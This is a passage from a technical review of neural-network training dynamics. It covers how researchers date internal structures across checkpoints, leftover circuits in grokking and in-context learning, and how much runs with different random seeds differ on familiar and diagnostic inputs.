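Here f(t) is the measurement at step t, and Δ is a fixed number of steps. Suppose, in an invented example with Δ = 5,000, that a structure's score is 0.22 at step 15,000, 0.24 at step 20,000 and 0.50 at step 25,000, and is nearly flat before and after. The score rises by 0.02 in the 5,000 steps before step 20,000 and by 0.26 in the 5,000 steps after it, so the bend there is 0.24. This is the largest bend on the curve, so the structure's date is step 20,000. The formula gives a date for every curve, even a straight line with a little noise, so researchers should also report the size of the bend.

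Widely spaced checkpoints can hide the order of events. If the related behaviour breaks at step 25,000 but checkpoints exist only every 20,000 steps, both breaks will appear to happen at step 20,000. In the MultiBERTs runs, the checkpoints were too far apart for Chen and colleagues to date the rise of grammatical attention, which had levelled off within the first 20,000 steps.

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically derive their measures from the mechanism in the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. These measures can miss a structure that the network used early in training and then lost, so anyone looking for leftovers should also analyse an early checkpoint and follow its structures forwards. Pass-or-fail scores can also mislead, because accuracy can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Chen and colleagues still found the breaks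 when they repeated their analysis with continuous measures.

With the dates in hand, the researcher silences the structure at several checkpoints and measures the effect on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately. An early structure can meet three fates, and each should give a different pattern:

| Fate | At the end of training | Effect of silencing it early | Effect of silencing it at the end |
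|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Absent or very weak | Harms the early behaviour | None, because little is left |
| Reused | Present, but working with different parts | Harms the early behaviour | Harms the later behaviour |
| Kept without use | Present | Harms the early behaviour | None on familiar inputs, perhaps some on unfamiliar ones |

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* warns that a true leftover can fail the last test if the rest of the network has adapted to it.

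### Suppressing a structure during training

Chen and colleagues also intervened during training, on the grammatical attention heads that Saphra used as her example. They added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ suppresses the specialisation, a negative λ promotes it, and setting λ to zero partway through training ends the suppression. The test of grammatical ability has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, patients respect "themselves" in the correct sentence and "himself" in the faulty one. A model is right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows averages over three seeds.

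| Grammatical attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar score at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar score at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

The timing of the release mattered a great deal. At around step 6,000, the suppressed models abruptly improved, apparently because they had learned to use words further away in the text. Releasing the suppression during this change produced the worst models on every measure. Releasing it later did less damage, but grammatical attention never rose suddenly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two strategies compete, and that a model can't go through the first change and then the second.

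Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that a finished model still needs the specialisation, because permanent suppression removes it from both the learning process and the finished model. Switching the penalty on only after grammatical ability has developed would test whether the model still needs it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect some closely related property of attention.

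The brief suppression covered only 1% of the 300,000 steps and no longer affected the scores, but it left a lasting trace in the models' predictions. On average, these differed more from the predictions of ordinary models than the predictions of two ordinary models with different seeds differed from each other. The models' internal similarity to ordinary models, as measured by CKA, had moved back towards the usual level between seeds.

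### Removed: memorisation after grokking

Networks that learn modular addition give the clearest example of leftovers being removed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, a network built around attention heads, on this task with 113 as the divisor. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Such networks show grokking, which means that they fit their training examples early, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then improve on them quite suddenly.

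The finished network used five frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues designed two ablations based on them that they could repeat at every checkpoint. Restricted loss, measured after removing everything except the five frequencies, tracks the general circuit. Excluded loss, measured after removing only those five, tracks memorisation. They used the two measures to divide the run into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its examples. From then until epoch 9,400, it built the general circuit while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorising parts faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

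In this experiment an epoch is a single training step, so dating the general circuit by its test accuracy would have placed its formation thousands of steps too late. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to when a mechanism formed if an older one is still interfering.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the clean-up to weight decay. Once the general circuit fits the training data, the loss is close to zero, so little gradient maintains the memorising weights. Their settings shrink every weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight without any gradient would fall to about 1% of its size over the 4,600 steps of the clean-up phase. The general circuit shrinks too, but any resulting error produces a gradient that restores it. The clean-up was not quite complete, since replacing the network's outputs with a fitted sum of its five waves cut the already tiny test loss by about four fifths.

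Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases in networks trained to combine permutations. The timing of the phases varies between experiments, however. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), another transformer learned modular addition with the same divisor and reached full test accuracy at step 1,939.

Researchers disagree about whether grokking requires a pressure towards small weights. Nanda and colleagues did not see it without such regularisation, but the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites work by Kumar and co-authors that did. The survey also describes experiments by Doshi and co-authors in which a network trained on partly corrupted data held both memorised answers and a general solution. Pruning the relevant neurons reduced the memorisation. Those neurons may not have been leftovers, since a network can only fit a wrong answer by memorising it.

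### Reused: the heads behind in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave 12-layer transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth image to label. Each character had the same label throughout training, and the eight examples always included the character in the ninth image, so a network could either copy the label from the input or recall it from its weights. To find out which the networks did, the researchers tested them on sequences that paired characters with arbitrary new labels, which a network can get right only by copying.

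In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had used the same set-up but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the ability had looked permanent. Most of the new experiments ran for 50 million steps. A series of checkpoints can show that a structure lasted until the end of the run, but the structure might still disappear with more training.

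Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had the opposite effect here to the one it had on modular addition. A moderate amount preserved the early ability, in-context learning, at least until the runs ended, and recall from the weights faded instead. This suggests that weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, regardless of which came first. The study used two seeds per setting. It didn't test large language models, so it doesn't show that in-context learning fades in them.

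In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that training had reused half of an early circuit. Their transformers had two layers of eight attention heads, and each input contained two labelled images and a third to label. In the early circuit, heads in the first layer attached information about each image to the label that followed it. Induction heads in the second layer then found the label whose image matched the new one and copied it.

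The later strategy was a hybrid in which the network remembered which label belonged to each character and copied that label from the input, regardless of the image beside it. Swapping the two labels in the input distinguishes the strategies, because relying on the pairing in the input then leads to a different answer from relying on memory. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, so the later one did not take over at a single moment. The takeover can reasonably be dated to the point at which half the answers followed each strategy.

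To find out which parts had changed, the researchers took each checkpoint and replaced the second half of the network with its final weights from the same run. This made little difference at any checkpoint after the induction heads had formed. When they instead fixed the first half at a chosen checkpoint, the behaviour stopped changing from then on. The transition had therefore happened in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous item to attending to the current one. The second-layer heads worked much as before but became part of a different strategy.

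Gradual reuse of this kind can mislead a researcher who studies only the finished network. Silencing the second-layer heads would harm the network's answers, so the researcher could easily conclude that the heads had formed for the later strategy. Swapping weights between checkpoints is more informative and is also a good way to test for leftovers. If the final version of a part still works in an earlier network that depended on that part, it has kept its old function.

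The sharing also explains why in-context learning appeared at all. Networks trained on data that required in-context learning learned slowly, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them second-half weights from the end of an ordinary run. The term "coopetition" describes this mixture of cooperation and competition, in which the slower strategy helps build parts that the faster one needs and later displaces it.

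The final second-layer weights may also carry a trace of their earlier role. In a comparison run whose data allowed only the later strategy, second-half weights supported in-context learning if taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training, but not later. The final weights of the ordinary run still supported in-context learning. That run's in-context stage may have preserved this ability, but the runs' data also differed throughout, which could have had the same effect.

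Whether an early structure lasts through training can depend on a small detail of the data. When the relevant image in the input was identical to the image that needed a label, in-context learning persisted to the end of training, and it showed no sign of fading in a larger 12-layer model either.

### Kept without use: the bracket networks

Some structures seem to remain after they stop being useful. Ranadive and co-authors, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that image classifiers need class-specific neurons only briefly, early in training. The cat neurons in Saphra's example would then be leftovers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that nearly unused neurons in a trained network can be removed without harm, or put to use again when the network learns a related task.

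The bracket-classification study by Li and colleagues contains a more detailed candidate for a leftover. Their 270 transformers had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, one of which was zero. The 1,000 unfamiliar strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were incorrectly nested. Judged by the nesting rule, a network that only counts brackets scores 0% on these strings, and one that checks the nesting scores 100%.

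A third group of 18 networks scored about 55%. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, and about 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket. On familiar strings, this rule would correctly classify every properly nested string and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. The networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so they must have had another way of classifying them.

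Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule comes from a vestigial circuit, which the network has learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. They give three reasons:

- The rule governed only one-layer networks without weight decay, 18 out of 30. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay followed the counting rule.
- Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have passed through a first-bracket phase.
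- The rule has no detectable effect on familiar strings.

This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for the phases is weaker than it appears. The researchers could check individual answers at only five saved checkpoints per run. Between those checkpoints, they inferred that a network was following the first-bracket rule from an accuracy of about 55%. But two- and three-layer networks also passed through that accuracy, and the saved checkpoints show that they weren't following the rule. The plotted phases also include only points in training when a network already classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. They show the rule disappearing, but they don't show that it ever helped with familiar strings, as it must have done to be a leftover.

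The role of weight decay is also uncertain. Some networks apparently dropped the rule without it. If the decay worked as it did in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the strongest setting would have shrunk an unused weight by only a millionth per step. Even if training took a separate step for each of the million examples, the weight would have kept 37% of its size. Other forms of weight decay can act much faster under Adam, but weight decay may instead have led training to a different solution without erasing anything.

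A network could also behave like the third group without any leftover. Every properly nested string begins with an opening bracket, so the rule "accept if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one" fits all the training data. The unfamiliar strings all have equal counts, so the first bracket alone would decide the answer. A network using this rule would behave exactly like the third group and would have nothing to suppress.

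A direct test would use runs with closely spaced checkpoints from step 0 and start by locating the circuit that carries the first bracket's influence to the output. If the circuit is a leftover, silencing it early in training should lower accuracy on familiar strings from around 75% towards chance. Silencing it at the end of training should leave accuracy and loss on familiar strings unchanged, but switch the answers on unfamiliar strings to those given by counting. If the network uses the combined rule, the circuit might form only alongside counting, or silencing it at the end might raise the loss on familiar strings by making correct answers less confident.

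### Attention that predicts a rule and works against it

Li and colleagues' other main finding, about heads that track nesting, complicates the ablation step. A string violates the nesting rule at any position where more brackets have closed than opened. In some two- and three-layer networks, a head consistently gave violating positions more attention than the rest, or consistently less. The researchers identified these heads using only familiar strings, then used them to predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Of the networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

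The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, and networks whose heads did this on unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule less after the ablation. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation. The presence of sign-matching heads had therefore predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the heads themselves made it follow the rule less. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

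Sign-matching heads are unlikely to be leftovers, because they were more common in networks with weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In a second experiment with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions, ablating a predictive type of head had essentially no effect on which rule the networks followed.

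Saphra's argument that chance variation between seeds can serve as evidence therefore needs a qualification. A structure that appears alongside a behaviour across many runs can be a reliable sign of it without contributing to it, and can even work against it.

A structure that seems unused when ablated on familiar inputs may still determine a network's answers on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket networks, flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Li and colleagues think that networks may contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but fail on others. Researchers who call a structure unused should name the checkpoint and the inputs they used in the ablation.

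## Checking whether runs with equal test scores behave alike elsewhere

A standard test set can't show which of two rules a network follows if both rules give the correct answer to every example. To find out, researchers run each network on diagnostic inputs, where the rules give different answers.

### Building and reading a diagnostic test

The researcher lists the rules that would fit the training data, then collects inputs for which those rules give different answers. For the photographs in which every horse has a watermark, the rules are "say yes if there is a horse" and "say yes if there is a watermark". They give opposite answers on pictures of horses without a watermark and on watermarked pictures of other things. A network scores 100% on these pictures if it follows the horse rule and 0% if it follows the watermark rule.

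Both kinds of picture are necessary. A network that always outputs "no" would be right about every watermarked picture without a horse, so on those pictures alone it would seem to have learned to recognise horses.

Suppose ten training runs with different seeds all score 98% on ordinary test pictures, but on the diagnostic pictures five score 95% and five score 5%. The average on the diagnostic pictures is 50%, the same as if all ten networks were guessing, but none of them is. A score of 5% is as informative as one of 95%, because a network that is wrong so consistently must be following some other rule.

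The standard deviation in this example is 47 points, which is hard to overlook, but a smaller one may not show whether the runs fall into two groups. Five runs at 70% and five at 30% have a standard deviation of 21 points, and so do ten runs spaced evenly from 19% to 81%. Researchers should therefore plot every run's score. They should also look more closely at any run near 50%, since it may be guessing or may follow one rule on some inputs and the other rule on the rest.

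### A hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

Earlier studies had found that small networks trained on artificial tasks could behave alike on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary training on natural text. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

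The diagnostic inputs came from HANS, a test set that checks for shortcuts such models are likely to learn. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, which fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing scores 50%.

| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, pairs like the training data | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
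| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Any two models also gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI examples on average. On HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer, all 100 models scored between 93% and 98%, so the models that did better on HANS were not simply labeling every pair as non-entailment.

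The failure on passive sentences recurred in every run, while performance on swapped sentences depended heavily on the seed. Fine-tuning BERT only once could not have shown which of these weaknesses would recur. But all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, so even the recurring failure could be an accident of that one pretraining run. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would make the models vary more.

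### Groups of runs and the barriers between them

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in many equally attractive low-loss solutions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this idea on the same 100 models by measuring loss barriers. Its measure for each pair of models, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, the barrier over the whole line is zero, but the stretch from the second point to the fourth has a barrier of 0.2.

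A clustering program then sorted the models by these gaps into groups of 12 and 88, using only the loss on familiar MNLI examples. On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, the smaller group averaged 9.6% and the larger one 30.1%. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered set of words and that the larger group uses some syntax.

Models in the larger group had their own shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied every clause inside it. Such a model would classify "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as implying that the artist slept. Models in the smaller group tended to avoid this mistake, probably because they did not recognise the clause.

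*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) slightly overstates the match between grouping the models by barrier and grouping them by HANS score when it describes the two as essentially equivalent. The best model in the smaller group scored about 16%, and if the scores in the larger group are roughly bell-shaped, about a tenth of that group scored lower. The larger group's average is also well below the 50% that guessing would give, so a model's group shows which shortcut it tends to use, not whether it has learned the grammar.

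The models in the smaller group might simply have been less trained, a worry that Saphra described in The Gradient. To check this, the researchers repeated the grouping at three points during the training of another 100 BERT models, which were fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. Models near the boundary sometimes moved to the better group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. Slow training therefore explains some of the group membership, but not all. The check covered only three passes through the data, so the groups could still come together with much longer training.

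The smaller group averaged 83.9% on MNLI and the larger one 84.4%, but the smaller group did better on the clause pairs, which counts against the explanation that it was simply worse overall. The evidence against this explanation is weaker for the duplicate-question models. Their groups' averages were 7 standard deviations apart on the ordinary test but only 2.4 apart on the diagnostic one, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnostic set may not capture the real difference between the groups.

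Such groups do not always form. Among 48 models fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one was separate from the rest. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups on MNLI. Training the classifier first, with BERT frozen, also largely removed the groups.

Small groups are easy to miss. If 12% of runs belong to one, five runs have a 53% chance of including none of them.

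### How the data decide whether seeds agree

Both McCoy and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues held the training data fixed. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied it in *Sometimes I am a Tree* and found that its composition determines whether different seeds lead to the same behavior. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

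Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The data also included statements that the network only had to copy, and the researchers varied these. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn sentence. Others had any extra clause at the end, so nearby words were enough to match the verb with its subject.

All the networks scored 100% on familiar questions. When none of the statements they copied had a middle clause, none of the 50 seeds learned the grammatical rule. When all the statements had one, the networks strongly favoured that rule. The copied statements therefore affected how the networks formed questions, even though the questions did not favour either rule. With a mixture of statements, some seeds learned the grammatical rule and others the cruder one.

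Many runs never settled. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated

instability = average change in diagnostic accuracy from one checkpoint to the next

For example, scores of 20%, 80%, 30% and 80% change by 60, 50 and 50 points, so the instability is about 53 points. Every stable run ended near 100% or near 0%. Unstable runs could finish anywhere in between, so the two groups are clear only if the researcher leaves out the unstable runs. An unstable run's final score depends partly on when training happened to stop, so researchers should give the diagnostic test at several checkpoints.

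The results also depended on how varied the copied statements were. With fewer than five sentence structures, the networks handled the structures they had seen but learned no general rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and results differed between seeds. With 50 or more, nearly all the runs settled on a rule. A modest change to the data can therefore remove a split between seeds, so a researcher who finds such a split should report the dataset as part of the result.

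### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Chance can also determine whether a network acquires an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, one group of runs mostly succeeded and another mostly failed.

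This could explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. If a larger network raises the share of successes from 40% to 60%, the mean score rises only from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Researchers who train one model at each size will probably see a sudden improvement, although the probability of success rose gradually.

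Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a public language model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They did 80 runs for each proportion of MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero. When they made up 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. When they made up more than 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher.

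The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower group had failed to learn the answer format, so the split is weak evidence about general knowledge. The runs also shared most of their pretrained weights, so they can stand in for full retraining with less compute but aren't equivalent to it.

The loss on MMLU questions also had two peaks, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create the groups. The training loss had a single smooth peak, so it did not reveal this difference between the runs.

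Larger models were more consistent between runs in one experiment but not in another. With 10% MMLU data, every run of a version with 1.5 billion weights scored around the guessing level or better. But on the question-forming task, when 90% of the copied statements favoured the grammatical rule, three-layer networks scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. Each larger network applied one rule more consistently, but which rule depended on the seed.

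### The case that variation between runs is mostly harmless

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most differences in test score between repeated runs mean very little. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

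To find out whether the high-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. Picking the best of many seeds would therefore have been almost useless, because the top networks had mostly been lucky with particular images.

He explains this by showing that a network's errors on different images are nearly independent. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and let n be the number of images. If the errors are fully independent, then

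variance of the test score = (1/n²) × sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all images

The independence assumption predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost the same as the measured value. It also fits a pair of images that 36.2% and 60.7% of the runs classified correctly. Independence predicts that 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Subtracting the predicted variance from the measured variance leaves a standard deviation of only 0.033 points for real differences in quality between runs.

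Jordan also proves that some variation in test scores is unavoidable if the runs are calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that among images which 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. For a task with two classes, the variance between runs is about the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.22 points, so a difference of that size between two runs is not evidence that they learned different rules.

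Jordan found two exceptions among standard training procedures. One was fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on a small paraphrase task, which is known to be unstable. Over 1,000 runs, the real differences in quality had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. The other was testing on unfamiliar kinds of input. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches, and he did not know why.

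### Why both sides can be right

Jordan's main result concerns inputs like the training data, whereas McCoy and colleagues found their large differences on inputs chosen to separate rules. The formula for the variance shows why this matters. When errors are not independent, it has a second part:

variance of the test score = (1/n²) × (sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + sum of the covariances between different examples)

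The covariance between two examples is positive if runs that get one wrong also tend to get the other wrong. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples, and half of all runs get each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the score across runs is 0.5 percentage points, and it shrinks as the test set grows. If one rule determines every answer, each run gets all the examples right or all of them wrong, and the standard deviation is 50 points regardless of the number of examples. Diagnostic examples are similar by design, so a single rule can determine the answers to most of them.

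The BERT models fit both accounts. Two models disagreed on 6.9% of MNLI labels, so the average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is at most half of that. On the test's 9,815 examples, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points and a typical range of about 0.9 points among 100 models. The actual range was 1.2 points, so luck with particular examples could account for most of it. The half-point difference between Juneja and colleagues' two groups may account for some of the rest. But on the swapped sentences the standard deviation was 17 points, which independent errors could produce only in a test with eight or fewer examples.

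"Harmless" also refers only to overall accuracy. If 36.2% of runs classify an image correctly, the answer for that image depends on the seed, which matters to anyone who cares about that image. Jordan's result shows that the networks are about equally accurate overall, but not that they work in the same way.

### Language models across seeds

Few researchers repeat the training of large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even repeated fine-tuning is rare because of its cost. The most detailed comparisons of pretraining therefore use small models.

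*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* compares the probabilities that five PolyPythias runs of each size give to every possible next token. It measures the difference between two models p and q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p(token) × log(p(token)/q(token))

This is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Unlike a test score, it can detect differences that don't change the top answer.

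The models all began by giving every token nearly the same probability. Between about steps 16 and 256 they became much more alike, as they learned how common each token is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, because they began to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as different from each other as they had begun. The loss fell throughout, so models can improve while becoming less alike.

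At the end of training, models with different seeds agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", and least on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more than they had at the start. Ordinary text consists largely of common tokens, so an average over it can hide these differences.

The paper on convergence probably overstates how much healthy runs of its largest models, with 410 million weights, differ, because its five seeds include seed 3, one of the two outlier runs in PolyPythias. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that both outliers were much further from the other runs than the other runs were from each other, and left both out of its main comparison.

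Studies of fine-tuning have also tested larger models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which adapts language models to recognise speech, reports the closest parallel to the BERT result. Across six seeds, the error rate varied by 0.04 points on recordings like the training data and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. For a model with 8 billion weights, the ranges across three seeds were 0.06 and 2.66 points. A seed's error rate on recordings like the training data did not predict its error rate on Common Voice.

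Seeds also affect safety results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs of a model with a billion weights, using the same data and settings, produced harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Part of that range came from randomness in generating the answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) generated answers without randomness and varied only the fine-tuning seed. Variation between training runs was still about twice the error bar that researchers usually report, which doesn't include variation from retraining.

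How much runs vary between seeds depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models in five ways with three seeds each, and scored their agreement with the US Democratic Party. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, generally reduced this variation.

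Other results suggest that the choice of seed often makes little difference. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical test and training condition. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and the gap exceeded 0.160 in only a tenth of cases. But the score compresses differences at or below chance, so it would barely distinguish a model that guesses from one that consistently follows the wrong rule.

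There is less evidence about what happens inside these models. According to *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), studies claiming that reinforcement learning changes a model's internal workings have not compared those changes with the differences between repeated runs. It cites one case in which the strongest of 146 sparse-autoencoder features ranked first in only one of five runs.

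The speech results show that runs of a model with 8 billion weights can differ little on familiar inputs but a lot on other inputs. It is unknown whether runs of such models also fall into groups that follow different rules. Most of these studies used three to six seeds, and three runs would have a 68% chance of missing a group as rare as the smaller BERT group.

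## Changing the history, and what further training erases

Suppose a researcher trains one network on task A and then task B, and trains an identical copy on B and then A. The copies will end up different, mostly because networks tend to lose their ability at an old task while they learn a new one (catastrophic forgetting), so each copy will be better at the task it learned last. To find out whether the earlier order has a lasting effect, the researcher has to give both copies the same final stage of training.

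### Two histories with one ending

In a shared-final-phase experiment, two copies of a network start from the same weights but go through different middle phases, such as task A then B for one and B then A for the other. Both then train on a third task, C, with the same batches in the same order. If the training program gives exactly repeatable results, only the middle phases can have caused a difference that remains after C. The shared phase can last as long as the researcher likes, which gives the difference time to disappear, whereas the copies in the branching experiments of Frankle and colleagues received different data until the end of training.

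Ertuğrul Mutlu used this design in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (September 2026) to train small classifiers of handwritten digits. Task A was the digits 0 to 4, and task B was 5 to 9. Each copy made ten passes through each task, roughly 4,700 training steps in all, and then trained on all ten digits together. Before this last phase, Mutlu cleared the optimiser's running average of past gradients so that only the weights could carry history into it. The main experiment had 20 pairs, each with its own seed.

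Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks classified at least 97% of the test digits correctly and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs reached this standard within 10,000 shared steps. To compare the networks internally, Mutlu used

history score = 1 − average CKA of two layers

where CKA is the similarity score described earlier, so a history score of 0 means that it finds no difference. The matched pairs had a mean of 0.139, with individual scores from 0.103 to 0.212. They also gave different answers for about 3% of the test digits.

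The networks disagreed a lot for how accurate they were. After 10,000 shared steps, the two groups averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy and disagreed on 2.7% of digits. At least one network is wrong whenever two disagree, so with error rates of 1.4% and 1.5%, they could have disagreed on at most 2.9%. If accuracy and disagreement were measured on the same images, the networks in a pair made hardly any of the same mistakes.

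More shared training did not remove the internal difference. Mutlu continued training five pairs to 50,000 shared steps, more than ten times as long as the phases that differed. Their mean score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000. At 50,000 steps, their accuracies differed by only 0.18 points on average. The score rose in four of the five pairs, but this sample is too small to establish that such differences grow.

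The effect does not require the two tasks to have separate labels. In the earlier pairs, each middle phase used only half of the labels, which could have explained the effect. Mutlu therefore ran five more pairs in which task A was upright digits and task B was the same kinds of digits turned by 90 degrees. All five became matched, with a mean score of 0.162.

The two histories left the networks with much the same information about the digits, but it was arranged differently, which mattered slightly when labels were scarce. Mutlu froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer. With 25 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers for networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were 1.0 point more accurate on average. With 500 examples, the advantage shrank to 0.09 points, which was practically zero according to Mutlu's statistical test.

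### What the history score is missing

Mutlu reports no baseline from pairs that learned the tasks in the same order. A useful baseline would be two copies that both learned A before B but saw the images within each task in a different order. If their histories were identical, repeatable training would give them identical weights and a score of exactly 0. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training can send two copies to different solutions. Perhaps any early difference would leave a score of about 0.14, in which case the order of the tasks would have no special importance.

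The new classifiers provide some evidence that the order matters. A random disturbance should favour each member of a pair equally often. With 50 examples per digit and results averaged over five repeats, the network that had learned 0 to 4 first did better in 15 of the 20 pairs. An imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is suggestive at best, because Mutlu tried four training set sizes.

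The results also call for caution because they come from one author, one type of small network and a very simple dataset. Every experiment except the main one and its classifier test used only five pairs. The training also had no weight decay, which is often what removes old structure.

Part of the persistence may come from neurons that stop learning. Mutlu replaced the ReLU function with a leaky version that passes on 1% of a negative value instead of zero, so that a silent neuron still has a gradient. After 50,000 shared steps, the mean score was 0.115 with the leaky version and 0.155 with the ordinary one, and the leaky version scored lower in all five pairs. But the replacement affects the training of every neuron, so the experiment can't show that silent ones were responsible.

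### Starting weights that leave no trace in accuracy

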